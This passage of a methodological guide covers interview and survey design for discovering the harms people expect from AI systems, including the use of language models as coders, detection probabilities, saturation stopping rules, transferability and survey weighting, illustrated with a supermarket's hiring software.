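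The report should give each group's answers separately and explain where they disagree. Applicants and managers may disagree about a fact, such as how far down the list managers read, and the supermarket can check that in a trial. They may also agree on the facts but judge them differently. A manager may think it efficient to ring only the top five, while an applicant finds it insulting to spend 20 minutes on a form that nobody opens. A trial can't settle that, so the report should include both views and say who holds each. It should do the same when members of one group disagree.

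### Language models as coders

A language model can code a transcript in minutes, and a team with several hundred short interviews may have to use one. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) tested such coding on a two-hour focus group in which seven people with long-term illnesses discussed a planned AI tool for recommending physical activity. An expert panel agreed on ten codes and on which of them applied to each of 124 passages, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions. Two human analysts and three AI tools (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, which runs on ChatGPT) then applied the ten codes to the same passages without seeing one another's results.

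| | Two human analysts | Three AI tools | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 92.7% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Share of the panel's "yes" decisions found | 34% | 30% | 0% |

The last column follows from the study's figures but doesn't appear in the study. The panel answered "yes" in only 7.8% of cases, so a coder who never applied a code would have agreed with the panel 92.2% of the time. The tools did about as well as the human analysts, but both missed roughly two-thirds of what the panel had found. The panel members agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.93 before they settled their differences, but the second member was reviewing the first member's coding rather than coding from scratch.

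The tools were better than the human analysts at spotting remarks about how people and AI interact in healthcare (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.11) but worse at spotting remarks about involving patients in the design (0.02 against 0.15). When the tools had to come up with their own codes, they brought up AI even where the speaker's words had little to do with it. They also tended to describe a lack of personal care as a fault in the system, whereas the human analysts described how it felt to the patient.

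In that open-ended task, on average, 12.4% of the passages the tools cited had some fault. Most were minor, such as coding something the facilitator had said, and only 1.2% of the passages did not support the code at all. Hill and colleagues tested the tools on a single focus group, whose much-discussed subject may have made the task easier. Today's models are more capable, but a team using them should still measure how many harms the models miss.

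A score for how closely a model's themes match a researcher's can hide what the model's analysis has lost. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a researcher who specialises in disability in education. Both analysed interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical grouping, the two sets of themes scored 0.231. The model split the researcher's theme about power across three of its own themes.

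One student feared that the robots might have "sexism, racism, and ableism" in them. The researcher coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Although this pair of codes was one of the three closest matches in the study by a measure of similarity in wording and meaning, the model's code left out ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. But the study had only one human analyst, so it can't show how much a second person's themes would have differed from the first's.

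Published figures for agreement between language models and people are difficult to compare. The review *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* found agreement ranging from 36% to 99%. The high figures may mean little if they are not corrected for chance. When Camporese and colleagues tested four leading models on their comments about software flaws, the models were right more than 75% of the time, but correcting for chance halved that figure.

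When two models check each other's coding of a transcript, their quick agreement is a poor reason to trust a code. In Kim and Mitchell's *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), pairs of AI coders debated their disagreements. They were more accurate when they had a short codebook, and also when their debates were intense and stayed unresolved.

A model may also make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports that when models of that time coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, their errors varied with the speaker's characteristics. If the supermarket's model coded managers' interviews more accurately than applicants', the list of harms would tilt towards the managers' concerns, and the overall accuracy score wouldn't show it.

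The supermarket can check for this by having two people code a sample of transcripts from each group before they see the model's output, then comparing what the model missed in each group. If the model does well, it can code the rest, and a person can check every passage it cites. Someone should also read a few transcripts in which the model found no harm, because a remark like "She'd been off three years with our dad" is easy to overlook.

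## How many people are enough

If few people know about a harm, it gets onto the supermarket's list only if the team interviews one of them and that person mentions it. With a few dozen interviews, this depends partly on luck, and a simple probability calculation shows how much.

### The chance of hearing a view

Suppose a share *p* of a large group holds a view, such as that the hiring software will mark down people who have cared for a relative. If the team picks one member at random, the chance that this person doesn't hold the view is 1 − *p*. If it picks *n* people at random, the chance that none of them holds it is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

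1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed three groups of 11 people, 33 in total. If 10% of a group hold a view, a random sample of 11 members has a 69% chance of including at least one person who holds it (1 − 0.9¹¹). With 33 people the chance is 97%. For a view that 5% hold, the chance is 43% with 11 people and 82% with 33.

These figures assume that everyone who holds a view mentions it. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, points out that hearing something in an interview depends on three things: the participant has to know it, be willing and able to reveal it, and be talking to a researcher who notices it. Let *q* be the chance that someone who holds the view mentions it and the researcher notices. Each random participant then adds the view to the list with probability *p* × *q*, and the formula becomes:

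1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.5, a view that 10% hold is as hard to find as one that 5% hold and always mention.

| Share who hold the view | 11 people, all mention it | 11 people, half mention it | 33 people, all mention it | 33 people, half mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 69% | over 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% | 43% | 97% | 82% |
| 5% | 43% | 24% | 82% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 28% | 15% |

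The formula can also give the number of people needed to reach a chosen probability. Sim, Saunders and colleagues, in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, calculate that a 95% chance of hearing a view at least once takes 19 people if 15% of the group hold it and 29 people if 10% do. If only half of those who hold the view would mention it, the number needed in the 10% case rises from 29 to 59.

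Nobody knows *q* for interviews about AI harms, but it clearly depends on how the interviewer asks. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of answers in which people listed everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits, scary things or things that mothers do. Ten people's full lists included 95% of the most salient items (those that came up most often). When each person gave only three answers, ten people produced 53%. Harms are harder to list than fruits, but the result suggests that repeatedly asking "anything else?" may add as much as doubling the number of interviews.

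### What silence means

Suppose none of 11 applicants mentions that the questionnaire is hard to complete with a screen reader. If a share *p* of all applicants hold this view, the chance that 11 random ones include none of them is (1 − *p*)¹¹. If the team counts a chance below 5% as surprising, *p* can be as high as about 24% before the result becomes surprising. Nearly a quarter of all applicants could therefore hold the view, and 11 random ones might still include none of them. With 33 people the limit falls to 9%. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

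Strictly, this is an upper limit on *pq*, the share of applicants who hold the view and would mention it. If only half of those who hold it would mention it, up to 48% of applicants could hold a view that none of the 11 mentioned. Researchers should therefore report that none of the 11 mentioned the problem, not that applicants weren't worried about it.

The formula for large groups is too pessimistic when the group is small. Suppose a region has 15 store managers, one of whom knows that colleagues ignore low-ranked applicants. A team that interviews 11 of the 15 has an 11 in 15 chance, or 73%, of including that manager, while the formula gives 53%. If the team interviews all 15, it can miss only what the managers don't say.

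### Comparing two groups of 11

Small groups are even less useful for comparisons. If 5 of 11 builders bring up surveillance but only 1 of 11 organizational governors does, that is not enough to show that builders worry about it more.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if a person's group makes no difference. Six of the 22 people raised the subject, and there are 74,613 ways to choose 6 people out of 22. At least five of the six are builders in 5,544 of them, and at least five are governors in another 5,544, so the chance is about 15%. Researchers usually require a figure below 5% to call a difference statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the groups differ.

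A team that compares many harms will find some gaps like this by luck. If six people mention each of ten harms and the two groups don't differ at all, the team should expect one or two of the ten to split 5 to 1 or more unevenly. With 11 people per group, a gap of 5 to 0 or 7 to 1 would pass the test. With 22 people per group and the same shares, the split would be 10 to 2, and the chance of a split at least that uneven arising by luck would fall to 1.6%.

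A weak result doesn't show that the groups agree, since 11 people per group is too few to detect most differences. A large gap may come from *q* rather than *p*, for example if the interviewers ask only one group about remedies outside the product, as Kawakami and colleagues did with governors. The reasons people give are often better evidence of a difference than the counts. If builders describe what the sensors record while governors talk about legal liability, the team has learned something about how the groups think, even though it can't tell which worries more.

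### When new interviews stop adding anything

Few interview researchers make these calculations. Many say they stopped at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. In *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018) reviewed 214 interview studies about health. Many did not justify their sample size, and those that did most often cited saturation or practical reasons. *How many interviews do I need?*, a review of 562 management studies in six leading journals, found samples of 2 to 682 interviews and little or no relationship between the number of interviews and the method.

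The best-known number, 12 interviews, comes from *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), in which Guest, Bunce and Johnson re-examined 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how women discuss sex and how truthfully they answer researchers. They counted the new codes in each batch of six transcripts. The first six interviews from Ghana produced 80 codes, the next six added 20 and the remaining 18 added only 9, so the first 12 produced 92% of the codes from Ghana. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more.

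The codes the team missed in the first 12 interviews were mostly less common ones, as the formula would predict. By then the team had found 97% of the 36 codes that turned out to be most frequent, but only 82% of the 39 least frequent. The women had much in common, and all answered the same main questions in the same order. A supermarket that interviews students, carers and former managers with a looser set of questions would probably need more than 12 interviews.

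Later research mostly supports numbers in this range. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 23 articles that tested for saturation. The articles that used real data generally found it after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups, especially where participants were similar and the study had a narrow aim. Studies that spanned several countries needed more.

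Understanding an issue also takes more interviews than identifying it. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a study by Hennink and others in which nine interviews were enough to identify the issues, but capturing their different meanings took 16 to 24. After nine interviews, the supermarket might know that applicants dislike instant rejections. It might need twice as many to learn that one applicant feels insulted, another suspects age discrimination and a third stops applying anywhere.

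A team looking for themes that recur in several places needs even more interviews. *How many interviews are enough to identify metathemes* (Hagaman and Wutich, 2017) used interviews with 132 people at four sites about problems with water. Sixteen or fewer interviews were enough to find the common themes at a site where people were similar, but finding themes that cut across all the sites took 20 to 40. That figure is per site, not in total, as a later review co-written by Wutich clarifies (*Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024). A supermarket chain that wanted to know which harms applicants expect across all four of its countries might need 80 to 160 interviews.

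Finding the last few codes can take as many interviews as finding all the others. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, reanalysed five sets of online interviews with patients or doctors, each with 30 to 70 participants. In these studies, 90% of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews. Finding all of them took 30 to 67, which was nearly every interview the teams had done. Depending on the study, 44% to 64% of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point came up in only one interview.

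Squire and colleagues conclude that 90% may be a sufficient target. That is reasonable for a study of how doctors use drug labels, where a missed code may be little more than an unusual answer. It is riskier for a list of harms, because a code that appears in only one interview may record that a blind applicant can't apply at all.

Wutich and colleagues cite the range of 30 to 67 interviews as a sign that online interviews may require larger samples than interviews in person. But that range is for finding every code, whereas the usual recommendations are for finding about 90% of them. To find about 90%, the online studies needed 15 to 23 interviews, which is still more than Guest, Bunce and Johnson's 12.

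Saturation can also come early simply because people say little, so each new interview adds little. Weller and colleagues expected studies to reach saturation sooner when each person gave more answers, but found the opposite. If ten cashiers distrust the interviewer and all say that the software "sounds fine", the team would reach saturation after two interviews.

### A stopping rule, worked through

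A team's claim that it has reached saturation is hard to check unless the team explains how it decided. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a rule with three settings. The base size is the number of early interviews used for comparison. The run length is the number of later interviews considered together. The new information threshold is how small the share of new themes, compared with the base, must be before the team may stop.

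Here is an invented record of the supermarket's interviews with applicants:

| Interview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harms | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The team chooses a base of four interviews, a run of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produced 20 different harms, so it divides the new harms in each run by 20:

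1. Interviews 5 and 6 added three harms. 3 ÷ 20 = 15%, so the team continues.
2. Interviews 6 and 7 added two. 2 ÷ 20 = 10%, so it continues.
3. Interviews 7 and 8 added one. 1 ÷ 20 = 5%, so it stops.

The team would report saturation at "6+2" interviews, meaning six to reach it and two more to confirm it. It would never interview the tenth applicant, who is blind and would have named three harms that nobody else had thought of.

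Stricter settings help only a little here. The team would stop after nine interviews if it used a run of three, or if it kept the run of two but required no new harms. It would have gone on to the tenth only if it required three interviews in a row without a new harm.

A study can also meet a low threshold while its interviews are still revealing new harms at a steady rate. In this example, one new harm in every two interviews is within the 5% limit, but at that rate the next 20 interviews would add ten harms, half as many as in the base.

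Guest, Namey and Chen admit that a team can't know what further interviews would have produced. They tested the rule on three real sets of interviews, drawing 10,000 random samples from each and shuffling the order. With a run of two and a 5% threshold, the rule typically indicated saturation after six interviews in two of the sets, when a team would have found 78% or 79% of the codes in the full set. In the third set, which came from women in Kenya and South Africa and was more varied, the rule indicated saturation after eight or nine interviews, with roughly a third of the codes still missing.

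The rule is still better than simply claiming saturation, because readers can see how strict the team was. It works best for common themes, so a team that cares about rare but severe harms should use it to decide when to stop interviewing similar people, then look for people who differ from them.

### Are themes there to be counted?

Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer a way to choose the number of participants before the interviews begin. The researcher decides how rare a theme is worth finding, how many mentions of it are enough and what chance of getting that many is acceptable. Fugard and Potts calculate that a study needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of at least two mentions of a theme with 10% prevalence.

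If each of 29 people has a 10% chance of mentioning a theme, the chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and the chance that exactly one does is 29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸, or 15.2%. That leaves an 80.1% chance that at least two do. A second mention helps to guard against a misunderstanding or a false report. One credible account is often enough to show that a harm is conceivable, and the chance that at least one of the 29 mentions the theme is 95%.

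Fugard and Potts present their calculation as a planning aid, not a "ritualistic requirement", but it drew several critical replies. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems with Fugard and Potts' (2015)*, Braun and Clarke argue that it treats themes like diamonds scattered in the sand, which a researcher will find by walking far enough. In their reflexive approach, a theme doesn't exist until an analyst creates it from the transcripts. They accept that the calculation may be of some use to researchers who fix their codes early and measure agreement between coders.

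Their objection holds for a theme such as "Nobody looks down the list unless someone puts in a word", which the supermarket's team built from several people's remarks. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of applicants "have" this theme, so the team can't use a formula to work out how many applicants to interview to find it. Sim and colleagues add that a theme's definition may change during the analysis, so its prevalence can't be known in advance.

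But the arithmetic still applies to the material from which analysts build themes. Whether an applicant says that her screen reader can't operate the sliders depends very little on the analyst's interpretation. If nobody says it, the analyst can't build a theme about inaccessible forms. The formula gives a rough idea of how likely it is that nobody will say it.

Braun and Clarke also warn that a larger sample can make an analysis shallower, and the formula with *q* supports this. Suppose a researcher reads 30 transcripts carefully enough that *q* is 0.8. With 60 transcripts and the same deadline, she might hurry and notice only half as much in each, which would lower *q* to 0.4. The extra interviews would not improve her chance of finding a harm that 10% of people know about, which would be 92% with 30 transcripts and 91% with 60.

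### Why purposive samples don't fit the formula

The formula uses the same 1 − *p* for every participant, which is correct only if each participant has the same chance of holding the view, regardless of what the others think. This is approximately true if the team chooses people at random from the whole group. It is false for a purposive sample, in which the team chooses people for their role or experience. Such a sample can be more or less likely than a random one to include someone who holds the view.

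A team needs fewer interviews when it knows where to find the people it needs to hear from. If 2% of applicants use a screen reader, a random sample of 33 has only a 49% chance of including one of them. If the team instead asks a charity for blind people to introduce it to an applicant who uses one, it needs just one interview.

Van Rijnsoever used computer simulations to estimate how much such choices can reduce the number of sources needed. He created 1,100 imaginary populations, each with 5,000 information sources, such as potential interviewees, and sampled each population until every code had appeared at least once. In populations with 101 codes, where an average source revealed fewer than 10% of them, random sampling generally required more than 1,000 sources. Choosing only sources that each added at least one new code required about 46. Always choosing the source that added the most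 new codes required about 20.

The figures of 46 and 20 are optimistic. For the first, the simulation didn't count sources that added nothing new, but a real team would already have spent an hour interviewing each of them. The second requires knowing in advance who holds which information, and a team that knew this would have little need for the interviews. The simulation does show convincingly that the rarity of the codes matters much more than their number.

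When the members of a purposive sample resemble one another, it is less likely to reveal a harm than a random sample of the same size. The 33 people interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues worked for 12 organisations. A fear might depend entirely on the employer, because some companies have already used working-hours data to dismiss people and everyone who works there knows it. Interviewing three people at the same organisation would then be no more likely to reveal the fear than interviewing one. If the fear existed at 10% of organisations, the team would have had a 72% chance of hearing about it even if it had picked the 12 organisations at random, compared with 97% if it had interviewed one person at each of 33 randomly chosen organisations.

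The same problem arises when participants recommend friends for the next interviews, a method called snowball sampling. Sim and colleagues write that this method almost guarantees that participants' answers won't be independent. The answers of five people in a workshop aren't independent either, since each person has heard the others.

Some people will never take part. An applicant who thinks the supermarket keeps a list of complainers may ignore every invitation. If everyone who holds that view stays away, the team won't hear it, however many other applicants they interview. A different recruiter might reach some of these people.

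The formula therefore can't give the true chance that a purposive study missed a harm, but readers can use it to spot when a team claims too much. If a team interviewed 11 applicants and says that it would have heard about any serious problem, it should be able to explain why its sample was so much better than a random one. "We included two screen-reader users and three carers" is a good explanation for harms that affect those groups, but not for harms to people who share a phone with their family, if the team never thought to look for them.

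### Dividing forty interviews

Suppose the supermarket can afford 40 interviews. If it interviews only applicants, chosen at random, it has a 99% chance of including someone with a view that 10% of applicants hold, but no applicant can explain how the software scores a career gap. If it instead interviews 10 people from each of four groups (applicants, store managers, builders and personnel staff), it can trace how a harm would come about, but its chance of including an applicant with that view falls to 65%.

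A reasonable compromise would be 20 applicants, 10 store managers, 5 builders and 5 personnel staff. The applicants get the most places because their circumstances vary most and they have the most to lose. Twenty applicants chosen at random would give an 88% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 10% of all applicants. Five builders may be enough because they work on the same product, and one of them can often explain how a feature works.

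The team could reserve six of the applicants' places for people it already suspects face different risks, such as screen-reader users, carers and people who gave up halfway through the questionnaire. It could fill the rest from as many shops and recruitment routes as possible, then apply the stopping rule to each group separately. A single count for all 40 would mislead, because ten managers in a row could say the same thing and make the study look saturated while applicants are still naming new harms.

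Sim and colleagues recommend giving funders a provisional upper limit and explaining how the team will decide when to stop. This would let the supermarket's team move places between groups. If the sixth, seventh and eighth managers say nothing new while nearly every applicant still raises something new, the team can give the last two places reserved for managers to applicants, starting with the kinds of people it hasn't met yet.

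## From the people asked to everyone affected

After 40 interviews, the supermarket's team knows what 40 people expect from the hiring software. The board will ask what their answers mean for all applicants, perhaps 40,000 a year.

The team can answer in two ways. Statistical generalisation uses a sample to estimate what share of a population holds a view, and it works best with a random sample. Transferability is the extent to which a finding applies in another setting, and people judge it by comparing the two settings. It suits findings about how a harm comes about. Consider three claims the team might make:

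- **"About 30% of our applicants expect nobody to read their application."** A survey of randomly chosen applicants can support this. Twenty interviews can't.
- **"Carers will lose interviews wherever the software marks down career gaps and managers ring only the top few."** Interviews can support this, because they explain each step. It needs no percentage.
- **"Half of the country's jobseekers fear hiring software."** If the only evidence is that 10 of the team's 20 applicants did, neither kind of reasoning supports it. The team didn't draw its sample from the country's jobseekers, and a percentage contains no mechanism that anyone could compare with another setting.

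To judge whether the harm to carers would occur elsewhere, another employer can check its own situation against the conditions the harm needs:

| Condition | Supermarket | Hotel chain | Hospital short of nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software marks down career gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers contact only the top few | Yes | Yes | No, they interview every qualified nurse |
| Does the finding carry over? | – | Probably | Probably not |

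The supermarket's team can't fill in the last two columns, because it doesn't know how hotels and hospitals recruit. It can only describe its own setting, with enough detail for others to compare it with theirs. "Managers have half an hour for 40 applications" is more useful to the hotel chain than "managers are busy".

### The same question in three occupations

For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 employees between January and April 2024. Eight worked in information technology, eight in restaurants and bars, and eight as doctors. In one-hour interviews, participants described their present job, then imagined doing it with an AI of their choice. Their expectations differed by occupation on some subjects but not others.

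| Expected with AI | IT workers (of 8) | Restaurant staff (of 8) | Doctors (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter working hours | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Less contact with colleagues | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Less recognition for their work | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Less job security | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts for judging whether their answers apply to others. Six restaurant workers expected no change in their hours because customers will arrive at the same times with or without AI. A supermarket cashier's shift also depends on when customers come in, so this reasoning probably applies to her too. Five restaurant workers expected their pay to hold up, partly because labour law protects it and partly because it depends on tips. This reasoning may not apply to the cashier, who gets no tips and whose country may have weaker labour law.

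All eight restaurant workers thought their social standing would rise because people would see that they could work with AI. Five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with eight people per group, but occupation may not be the only cause. Seven of the restaurant workers were in Europe and six of the doctors were in Asia. The groups also imagined different systems, so they may disagree about "AI" because they are judging different products. Restaurant staff pictured machines that take orders and clean, while doctors pictured software that fetches a patient's history or spots abnormalities in scans.

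The detailed results are a better starting point for applying these findings elsewhere than the summaries, which leave some of them out. When a group's answers were split between decline and no change, Ghosh and colleagues counted the group as expecting a decline. They write that IT workers and doctors expected their social image to suffer, although most people in each group expected it to stay the same. They also write that participants did not see AI as a threat to their job security, although three in each group did.

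Ghosh and colleagues advise caution about generalising across genders, ages and regions. Seventeen of the 24 participants were men, and the oldest was 46. A 60-year-old doctor might care less about growth opportunities and more about having to learn a new system just before retiring.

### Interviews first, then a survey

A two-stage design produces both kinds of finding. Interviews identify the harms and explain how they would happen, and a survey of a defined population then measures how many people expect them. The supermarket could run the survey like this:

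1. **Define the population.** "Applicants" is too vague. "Everyone who opened the questionnaire in the past 12 months" includes people who gave up halfway.
2. **Turn each harm into a question.** Use the participants' own words where possible, and test the questions on a few applicants.
3. **Draw a random sample.** Every person in the population needs a known chance of receiving an invitation.
4. **Ask an open question before the list.** After the neutral description of the software, people first say what they expect, then answer the same question about each harm.
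5. **Report the result for each group.** Carers and students may give very different answers.

Suppose 400 people answer and 120 of them (30%) expect nobody to read their application. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here it is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 4.5 percentage points, which gives a range from roughly 25% to 35%.

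That margin of 4.5 points accounts only for chance in who was selected, not for people who didn't answer. If the supermarket had to invite 2,000 people to get 400 answers, it doesn't know what the other 1,600 expect. The true figure among those invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 1,600 share the expectation, to 86%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely. The team could phone a random 50 of the people who didn't answer and see whether they differ.

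Large surveys of defined populations already exist. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) uses a representative survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024 how various technologies affect work. The supermarket can't take its percentages from such a survey, because workers are a different population from job applicants.

General questions also measure something different from the harms people describe in interviews. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reproduces seven survey questions about how positively or negatively people see digital technologies, including AI, for workplace purposes ranging from selecting applicants to automatically firing workers. Everyone answers about every purpose, so a researcher doesn't have to guess why someone didn't mention one. But a person who views AI in hiring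 "negatively" could be thinking of bias, privacy or the length of the application form. Researchers can use interviews to write more specific questions that would distinguish these concerns.

The survey can still measure only the harms on its list. If no interviewee mentioned that families share a phone, the survey won't include a question about it. That is another reason to keep the open question. If several people use it to describe something new, the team should interview some of them.

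### What 1,500 American workers volunteered

A survey can also let people name their own concerns. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) did this with workers in the United States. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for someone by planning the steps and using software tools.

From January to May 2025, the Stanford team recruited 1,678 people: 1,060 through the research panel Prolific, 184 through the freelancing site Upwork and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. It kept the 1,500 who worked in the 104 occupations with at least ten participants each. The sample was not random, and the team reports no weighting to correct for differences between the sample and the population. It compared the sample with official workforce figures and judged it broadly representative by sector, though the participants tended to be younger.

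Participants answered the question "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?" aloud. A language model extracted and summarised the relevant remarks, then grouped the summaries, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. 28.0% of participants (about 420 people) voiced a fear, a concern or another negative feeling.

The published shares for each concern refer only to those 420. Multiplying them by 0.28 gives the share of everyone who took part:

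| Concern | Share of those who voiced concern | Share of all 1,500 | Chance that none of 11 people mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is inaccurate, unreliable or not capable enough | 45.0% | 12.6% | 23% |
| AI will take their job | 23.0% | 6.4% | 48% |
| AI lacks human qualities | 16.3% | 4.6% | 60% |
| AI is of no use in their work | 15.6% | 4.4% | 61% |

The last column applies the detection formula to 11 people picked at random from the sample. A team with 11 interviews would more likely than not hear nothing about missing human qualities, the rarest of the three main concerns. Even with 33 interviews, the team would have a 21% chance of missing this concern. The fourth group, doubts about AI's usefulness, is rarer still, but such doubts aren't necessarily expectations of harm.

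Choosing different participants could make the missing human qualities easy to find. Workers who raised the subject spoke of losing the "human touch", creative control or a say in decisions. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating, on average, only 17.1% of their tasks, compared with 46.1% across all sectors. One art director said they would "never use AI to like replace artists". Eleven interviews with art directors would probably uncover this concern within a day, but they would reveal little about how common it is among accountants.

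### Why a volunteered concern is a low count

More participants fear losing their job than the 6.4% who brought it up. Participants were asked how they would use AI, and someone who answers "to summarise my emails" may still worry about being replaced. If half of those with this fear mentioned it, the true share would be about 13%; if only a quarter did, it would be about 26%.

The team's counting method may have lowered the figures further. The four shares add up to 99.9%, so the team seems to have counted each summary under only one heading. A worker who said both that AI makes mistakes and that it will take her job would then be counted under only one of them. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have held back for fear of losing their job or being monitored.

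The study therefore supports the claim that at least 28.0% of the participants had a negative feeling strong enough to bring up unasked, provided the language model sorted their remarks correctly. It does not show that the other 72% had no concerns. A closed question such as "How likely is it that AI will replace you within five years?" would give a better estimate of how many expect to lose their job. It would also include people who had never thought about it before, so the two figures measure different things and a report should give both.

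Some of these concerns may also go out of date quickly. Distrust of AI's abilities was the most common concern in early 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. A fear of losing the human touch depends less on how well the software works.

### Surveys about software that reads emotions

Kawakami and colleagues' 33 interviews about wellbeing software did not show how common the participants' hopes and fears are. Larger studies of emotion AI, which infers feelings from data such as faces, voices or text, partly answer this question.

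In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript under review, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed two groups of American adults. One was a sample of 300 that matched the country's population by sex, age and race. The other was 385 adults who were of colour, belonged to a minority gender or had a mental illness. Participants judged 56 short scenarios, which combined two settings (work and healthcare), two kinds of data and 14 purposes.

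Their judgments were generally unfavourable but depended on the purpose. At work, people were more positive about supporting the mental health of a whole group, improving the organisation's mental health services and making the workplace safer. They were more negative about diagnosing medical conditions. In the earlier interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, people had similarly expressed hopes for data about many workers and fears about data on individuals.

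However, the survey can't confirm the fears about individual data, because respondents were told to assume that the employer had workers' consent and kept the information confidential. Many of the fears in the interviews were about managers misusing data, and workers in other studies doubted that they could freely refuse consent. Respondents remained uneasy even when assuming consent and confidentiality, but the survey didn't measure how many expect a manager to withhold a promotion after seeing the data. A two-stage study would have included that question.

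A single average would also have hidden a difference between the two samples. The people from minority groups had more privacy concerns than the general sample, but they were more positive about purposes that could give them better support or access to care. An employer that read only the privacy results might cancel a service that some of these workers want.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that 395 American adults wrote in their own words. Participants thought emotion AI might support their wellbeing or reduce bias, but they were more concerned about risks to their wellbeing, their jobs and people who already face stigma. The 33 interviewees said similar things. The written answers appear to come from Roemmich and Andalibi's survey, so they are not independent support for its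 findings.

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) lists psychological harms, reputational harms, and harms to autonomy and relationships. Kawakami and colleagues' participants had described examples of all four, such as leaked emotional data that damages someone's image at work. When separate groups of participants describe the same kinds of harm, there is less reason to think that one team's storyboards gave participants the idea. But the agreement doesn't show how many workers share these fears.

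Even within one country, the answer depends on where the software would be used. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* describes a survey in which people of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than white people were, except in a few settings such as public spaces and job interviews. The supermarket would misjudge its applicants' views if it relied on the general result. The device also matters. According to Georgia Tech's account of research by Das Swain, monitoring on work devices is appropriate in many cases, but work apps on personal devices might be harder to accept.

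### Correcting a lopsided sample

A company's survey will often include too many office staff because they are easier to reach than warehouse staff. Weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to each answer from an under-represented group.

Suppose 1,000 workers answer a survey about monitoring software. Of these, 700 work in offices and 300 in warehouses, but 30% of the company's workers are in offices and 70% in warehouses. Among those who answered, 20% of the office staff and 50% of the warehouse staff are concerned about the software.

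| | Share of sample | Share of company | Concerned | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 70% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Warehouse staff | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33 |

Without weights, the estimated share of the workforce that is concerned is (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 29%. Weighting the same answers by the company's real proportions gives (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 50%) = 41%. A manager who saw only the first figure would think that fewer than a third of the workforce was concerned.

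The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 300 people. A common approximation for the effective sample size, the size of an equally precise random sample, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (700 × 0.43² + 300 × 2.33²) ≈ 570

(The result uses the unrounded weights.) The company paid for 1,000 answers but got the precision of about 570 answers. If it had known about the problem in advance, it could have invited more warehouse staff.

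Weighting changes the estimate only when the groups give different answers. Participants in the Stanford survey were younger than the workforce, but weighting by age alone would barely have changed their average desire for AI to take over their tasks. With other characteristics held constant, a person ten years older scored only about 0.03 points lower on a five-point scale.

Weighting also corrects only for the characteristics the researchers use. If all 300 warehouse workers who answered work the day shift, and night staff are more worried because the software flags their slower hours, the estimate of 41% is still too low. The company could weight by shift if it had asked about shifts and some night workers had answered.

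### The people no survey reached

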